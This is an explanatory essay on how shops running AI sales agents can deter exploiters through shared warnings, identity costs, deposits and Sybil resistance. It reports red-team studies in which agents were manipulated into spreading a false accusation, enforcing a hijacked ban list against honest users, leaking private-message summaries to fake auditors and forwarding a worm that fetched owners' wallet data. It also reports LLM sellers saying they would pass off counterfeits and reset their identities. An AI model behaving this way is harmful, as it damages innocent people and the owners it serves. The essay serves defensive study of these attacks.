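One operator's ledger can stop the $3 money pump after a single round, but the exploiter can then repeat it at another shop. If a thousand shops run the same agent and each keeps its own ledger, he takes $3 from each, or $3,000 in total. To stop him sooner, the shops have to warn one another about him.

### Punishment by strangers

People can deter cheating even if they rarely deal with the same partner twice. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extends the theory of long-term relationships to communities whose members keep changing partners. Anyone who cheats one member faces sanctions from others, and Kandori shows that imposing these sanctions can be in the members' own interest.

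A group can deter cheating even when its members know only what has happened to them personally. A member who meets a cheat stops cooperating with everyone he deals with afterwards, and they do the same, until the breakdown reaches the cheat. Members stay honest to avoid starting this. But a stateless agent that has been cheated treats its next customer as usual, so the breakdown doesn't spread past the first victim. Few shops would want to follow this rule anyway, because turning away every customer after one fraud would cost far more than the fraud did.

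Kandori's other main result is more useful for agents. A community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels by a fixed rule. Labels suit a stateless agent because somebody else stores them, and the agent only has to look up a customer's label at the start of each session. But the rule must consider why a member acted, or a shop that turns away a known cheat will get a bad mark for refusing a customer.

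### What a new name costs

A bad label does little harm to someone who can drop it and return under a new name. Suppose the shops ban a name after it has had k victims, and the exploiter gains g from each. He earns k × g under every name, so the threat of a ban deters him only if

identity cost > k × g

If k is 5 and g is $20, he earns $100 per name. If a new account costs $1, he nets $99 each time and can repeat this indefinitely. Requiring a deposit of more than $100, which he forfeits when the shops ban him, would make the scheme unprofitable.

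The number of victims depends on how many of them notice the exploitation. An agent in a money pump accepts each swap willingly and sees nothing to complain about, so someone who checks the accounts usually has to report the exploiter. If one victim in five reports him, he reaches five victims on average before the first report, and he can keep trading while the warning spreads. The table assumes that he gains $20 per victim and that the shops act on a single report.

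| Situation | Average victims per name | Earnings per name |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim reports at once | 1 | $20 |
| One victim in five reports | 5 | $100 |
| One victim in a hundred reports | 100 | $2,000 |
| One in five reports, and the warning takes ten minutes to spread while he makes 30 trades a minute | 305 | $6,100 |

No honest customer would leave a $6,100 deposit to buy a kettle. Instead, the shops could limit each new name to two trades in any ten minutes across all the shops combined. The delay would then add at most two victims, and a deposit of just over $140 would be enough.

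A refundable deposit costs honest customers much less than a fee of the same size. At 5% interest, leaving $101 with the shops for a year costs a customer about $5. If the shops wrongly ban one honest customer in a thousand, that adds an average of ten cents per customer, though each customer wrongly banned loses the full $101.

The shops can also raise the identity cost by treating newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from people with established reputations. For example, a shop might charge every new customer $5 extra on each of the first 21 purchases. An exploiter who had to pay these dues before he could do any damage would spend $105 on each name. But honest newcomers would also pay the $105 and never get it back.

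Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation. Their proof assumes that many players meet at random, stay for a limited time and can change their names, and that there is always a small chance that someone cheats by mistake. A community that welcomes every newcomer gives cheats nothing to lose, because they can return under new names.

Some shops may refuse all newcomers if new names are easy to create. Suppose a shop makes $2 from each honest newcomer and loses $20 to each exploiter. It profits from serving newcomers as long as fewer than one in eleven, or about 9%, are exploiters. If a thousand honest newcomers and five exploiters arrive in a month, the shop profits from serving them all. But if each exploiter uses 30 names, 150 of the 1,150 apparent newcomers, or 13%, are exploiters, and the shop does better to turn everyone away, including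 the thousand honest newcomers.

### One person, many names

An exploiter can also use many names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. A group of shops therefore can't rely on a vote to decide who is trustworthy, because one person may hold most of the votes.

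*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. The certifying authority must give each participant exactly one identity, which in practice requires manual or in-person checks, and it must find and cancel lost or stolen identities. For AI agents, it would have to certify the person or company behind the agent, because anyone can start another copy of an agent in seconds and certifying each copy would hardly limit the number of identities.

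The authority doesn't have to reveal who people are. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that the trouble with online anonymity usually comes more from how easily people can discard an identity than from the anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receives one pseudonym. A shop could then ban someone permanently without learning their name.

Privacy still limits how far shops can share warnings. If a customer uses the same pseudonym everywhere, the shops can combine what they know about him and may work out who he is. Using a different pseudonym at each shop prevents this, but it also prevents the shops from warning each other about him.

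### Agents that warned one another

Agents sometimes pass on warnings without any formal system. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tried over two weeks to break a group of AI agents that had email accounts, persistent memory files and a shared chat server.

One researcher separately asked two of the agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was following the same pattern with both of them. The researcher began with a normal conversation about research, then asked for a list of files, then asked them to move some. Mira asked the owner for guidance and, after more discussion, said it would stop complying with the researcher's file requests.

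A warning like this reduces k, because one agent's experience protects the next. But Shapira and colleagues could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have complied again in a later session.

The same two agents also showed that a second agent's agreement can add little evidence. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both correctly rejected the email. To check, they messaged the owner's chat account to ask whether it was really him and got a yes, but an impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. Mira nevertheless praised Doug's agreement as "good redundancy". Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and trusted the same account, so their agreement added almost nothing.

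Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes warnings that spread further. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted on a forum, exchanged private messages and traded with one another. They also voted on one another's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. After the researchers attacked the network several times, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents picked up the habit before anyone attacked them.

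Microsoft Research calls these findings early signs and does not report how often agents refused before and after the manifesto. Only a few agents started addressing security on their own. The post gained its influence from other agents' votes, which an exploiter can also try to win.

### False reports

In another test on the same network, an attacker got a well-regarded agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then prompted a few other agents to upvote and comment on the post. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented supporting details, such as attempts by the target to probe for access permissions. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. Nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker, who had risked an agent's reputation instead of his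 own.

One agent can be enough to spread an accusation. After the two-week study in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, told it that a named person was trying to harm him, and asked it to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. It also tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several recipients of the email were asking the researcher about it.

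Another researcher turned a blacklist against honest users. He persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. He kept control of the document and later added a table of banned members with alleged offences. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. Ash also sent the link to other agents unprompted.

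Not every attack worked. One agent decoded the hidden instructions in a fake system update and refused to broadcast it to other agents. Shapira and colleagues tested whether attacks like these can succeed and did not estimate how often they do. They also went against the software developers' advice that strangers shouldn't be able to message these agents directly.

When accounts are cheap to create, false reports are cheap too. If the shops ban a customer after five reports and accept reports from anyone with a $1 account, a malicious competitor can get an honest customer banned for $5. Requiring 50 reports would raise the cost to only $50, but it would also let a real exploiter take $1,000 from at least 50 victims before the shops acted. A deposit works better. If each account requires a $101 deposit, which the owner forfeits for a false report, five false reports put $505 at risk. The shops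 could also accept reports only from someone whose payment record shows a trade with the accused.

An attacker with several names can also interfere with an agent's attempts to check a claim. On Microsoft's network, an attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted a victim about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. Many agents complied. One replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with and a summary of each conversation. Others refused, one remarking that "a chorus is not a credential". An agent that receives matching reports needs to know whether they come from different people.

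### Ratings and deposits in simulated markets

Ratings, the most familiar form of shared reputation, work poorly against a seller who is about to leave. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research on eBay which found that negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. They also simulated a ten-round market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the older model GPT-4o. Sellers could offer good products or pass off poor ones as good, and buyers found out which they had bought only after paying.

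During the game, the researchers asked the sellers two-choice questions. All of them said they would sell poor products if it were the final round. 43.4% chose to exploit the start of the market, when buyers can't see a seller's history, and 63.4% said they would reset their identity if past fraud had earned them many bad reviews.

These percentages describe answers to interview questions, some of them hypothetical. In the market itself, about 13% of sales were counterfeit. The answers still fit the deterrence condition, because an exploiter who plans to drop his name after the next trade is in his final round, whatever round the other players think it is.

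The researchers compared this market with one in which a seller could back up a claim with a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer who received a poor product instead could pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the $8. The figures are averages over five runs of each market.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
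| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

A seller earned $4 on an honest sale of a good product and $6 on a counterfeit. If buyers challenge counterfeits with probability p, a seller who has paid a deposit earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars by cheating, which is less than $4 once p is above 25%. The deposit works even in the final round and against a seller with a new name, because he pays it before he can leave.

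The comparison understates how well ratings can work, however, because buyers had more money than there were goods to buy. They bought everything on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. Lei and colleagues calculate that a seller who cared only about profit should have cheated every time, earning $54 a round instead of $16. Ratings would matter more if buyers were choosier. The deposit also made little difference when the sellers first read a message about a price war, with 8.0 counterfeit sales compared with 9.8 under ratings alone.

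Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied ratings that do affect sales. Their platform can't check whether a seller's claims are true and sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. After each round it lowers the seller's reputation by

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, and τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints. The seller's current reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. Because buyers tend to question a trusted seller's claims less, λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. With the researchers' value of about 3.6 for λ, a top-rated seller loses 4.6 times as much reputation as a seller rated zero for the same excess of complaints.

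The allowance protects honest sellers, who kept 100% of their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under the other penalties the researchers tried. But it also lets a careful seller cheat some buyers. If 5% of satisfied buyers and 80% of misled ones complain, and the allowance is 7.5%, a seller can mislead one buyer in 30 without any penalty. The language models that the researchers told to exploit the allowance were bad at it and lied far too often, but a program that did the arithmetic would not make that mistake.

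The penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers lied. It protected buyers mainly by reducing the liars' sales. Lying fell only when the researchers told the seller, in a short note after each drop in reputation, to reconsider any recent behaviour that might have caused it. Without memory, sellers went back to lying once their ratings recovered. When the note stayed in their memory, the improvement lasted, and the share of invented claims fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model.

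So a bad rating may not deter an AI exploiter that never connects the rating with its own actions, though it will deter a person who runs such an agent and sees his income fall. Yang and colleagues did not test sellers who work together or seller reputations that carry across platforms, and shops that share warnings would have to deal with both.

### What a shared warning should contain

Computer security companies already exchange lists of malicious addresses and files, known as threat intelligence. Common rules for AI agents are at an earlier stage. According to Shapira and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 and named identity, authorisation and security as its priorities. Agents have come together online much faster than rules for identifying them have developed. Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening,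 but that figure doesn't measure how many people were behind them.

Shops that exchange warnings can name the exploiter or describe his trick. Naming him becomes useless once he buys another name, whereas a description of the trick helps against anyone who tries it and doesn't need to include personal data or accuse anybody.

A warning that describes a trick also teaches people how to use it. If a thousand shops receive the warning and only half update their agents on the first day, the other 500 are vulnerable to anyone who has read it. The shops could first send the description privately to those able to act on it, and publish it later. A model's provider can also train the next version to refuse the trick, which protects every operator who uses that version. Businesses that run older or downloaded models don't get this protection, and may not know they need to act.

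Attacks can spread through the same channel as warnings. On Microsoft's network, the researchers sent one agent a message with instructions to fetch its owner's private wallet data, return the data to the sender, and pass the same instructions on to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group and circulated for over twelve minutes. It led to more than 100 calls to language models, which the agents' owners paid for. An agent that follows any instructions from other agents would pass on such a message as readily as a real warning.

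Ordinary software can reduce this risk by accepting warnings only in a fixed format, such as an account number, a date and a payment reference, so that the agent never reads free text from strangers. But a description of a new trick rarely fits a fixed format, so a person may have to read it and write a rule for it. Microsoft Research also recommends limiting how often and how far agents can forward messages, and recording where each message came from.

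### One reputation for every copy

Exploiters exchange information too, so copies of an agent share a reputation. If a customer tricks one shop's agent and describes the trick on a public forum, readers can try it at every shop with a similar agent. A human salesman who gives in once mostly damages his own reputation, because his colleagues may be stricter.

A concession costs more when other people hear about it and demand the same. Suppose a customer insists on a $20 refund that he isn't entitled to, and refusing him would cost the shop $50 in lost business. Taken alone, the refund is cheaper. But if 100 other people hear about it and successfully make the same demand, the shop pays $2,020 in total. It does better to refuse and lose the $50, provided that people also hear about the refusal.

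Consistent refusal also protects all the copies. Suppose an exploiter thinks there is a 50% chance that a model accepts a bad offer 30% of the time and a 50% chance that it never accepts. If ten of the model's 1,000 copies, each at a different shop, refuse him, his estimate of the chance that it ever accepts should fall to under 3%, and he may well give up on the other 990. He would learn much less about the next person from the refusals of ten people.

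He can draw this conclusion only if the copies behave alike. Doug and Mira behaved differently, although they ran on the same model and received the same request. Someone who tried only one of them would have either given up too early, with Doug, or expected too much, with Mira.

A shop has too little reason to protect the reputation of a model it shares with other shops. If it gives in, it pays for its own refund, but the other shops pay for the refunds that follow at theirs. The model's provider has a stronger reason, since it will lose customers if the model becomes known for giving in. An exploiter can replace his name for a dollar, but the provider sells the model under its own name and can't easily drop that reputation.
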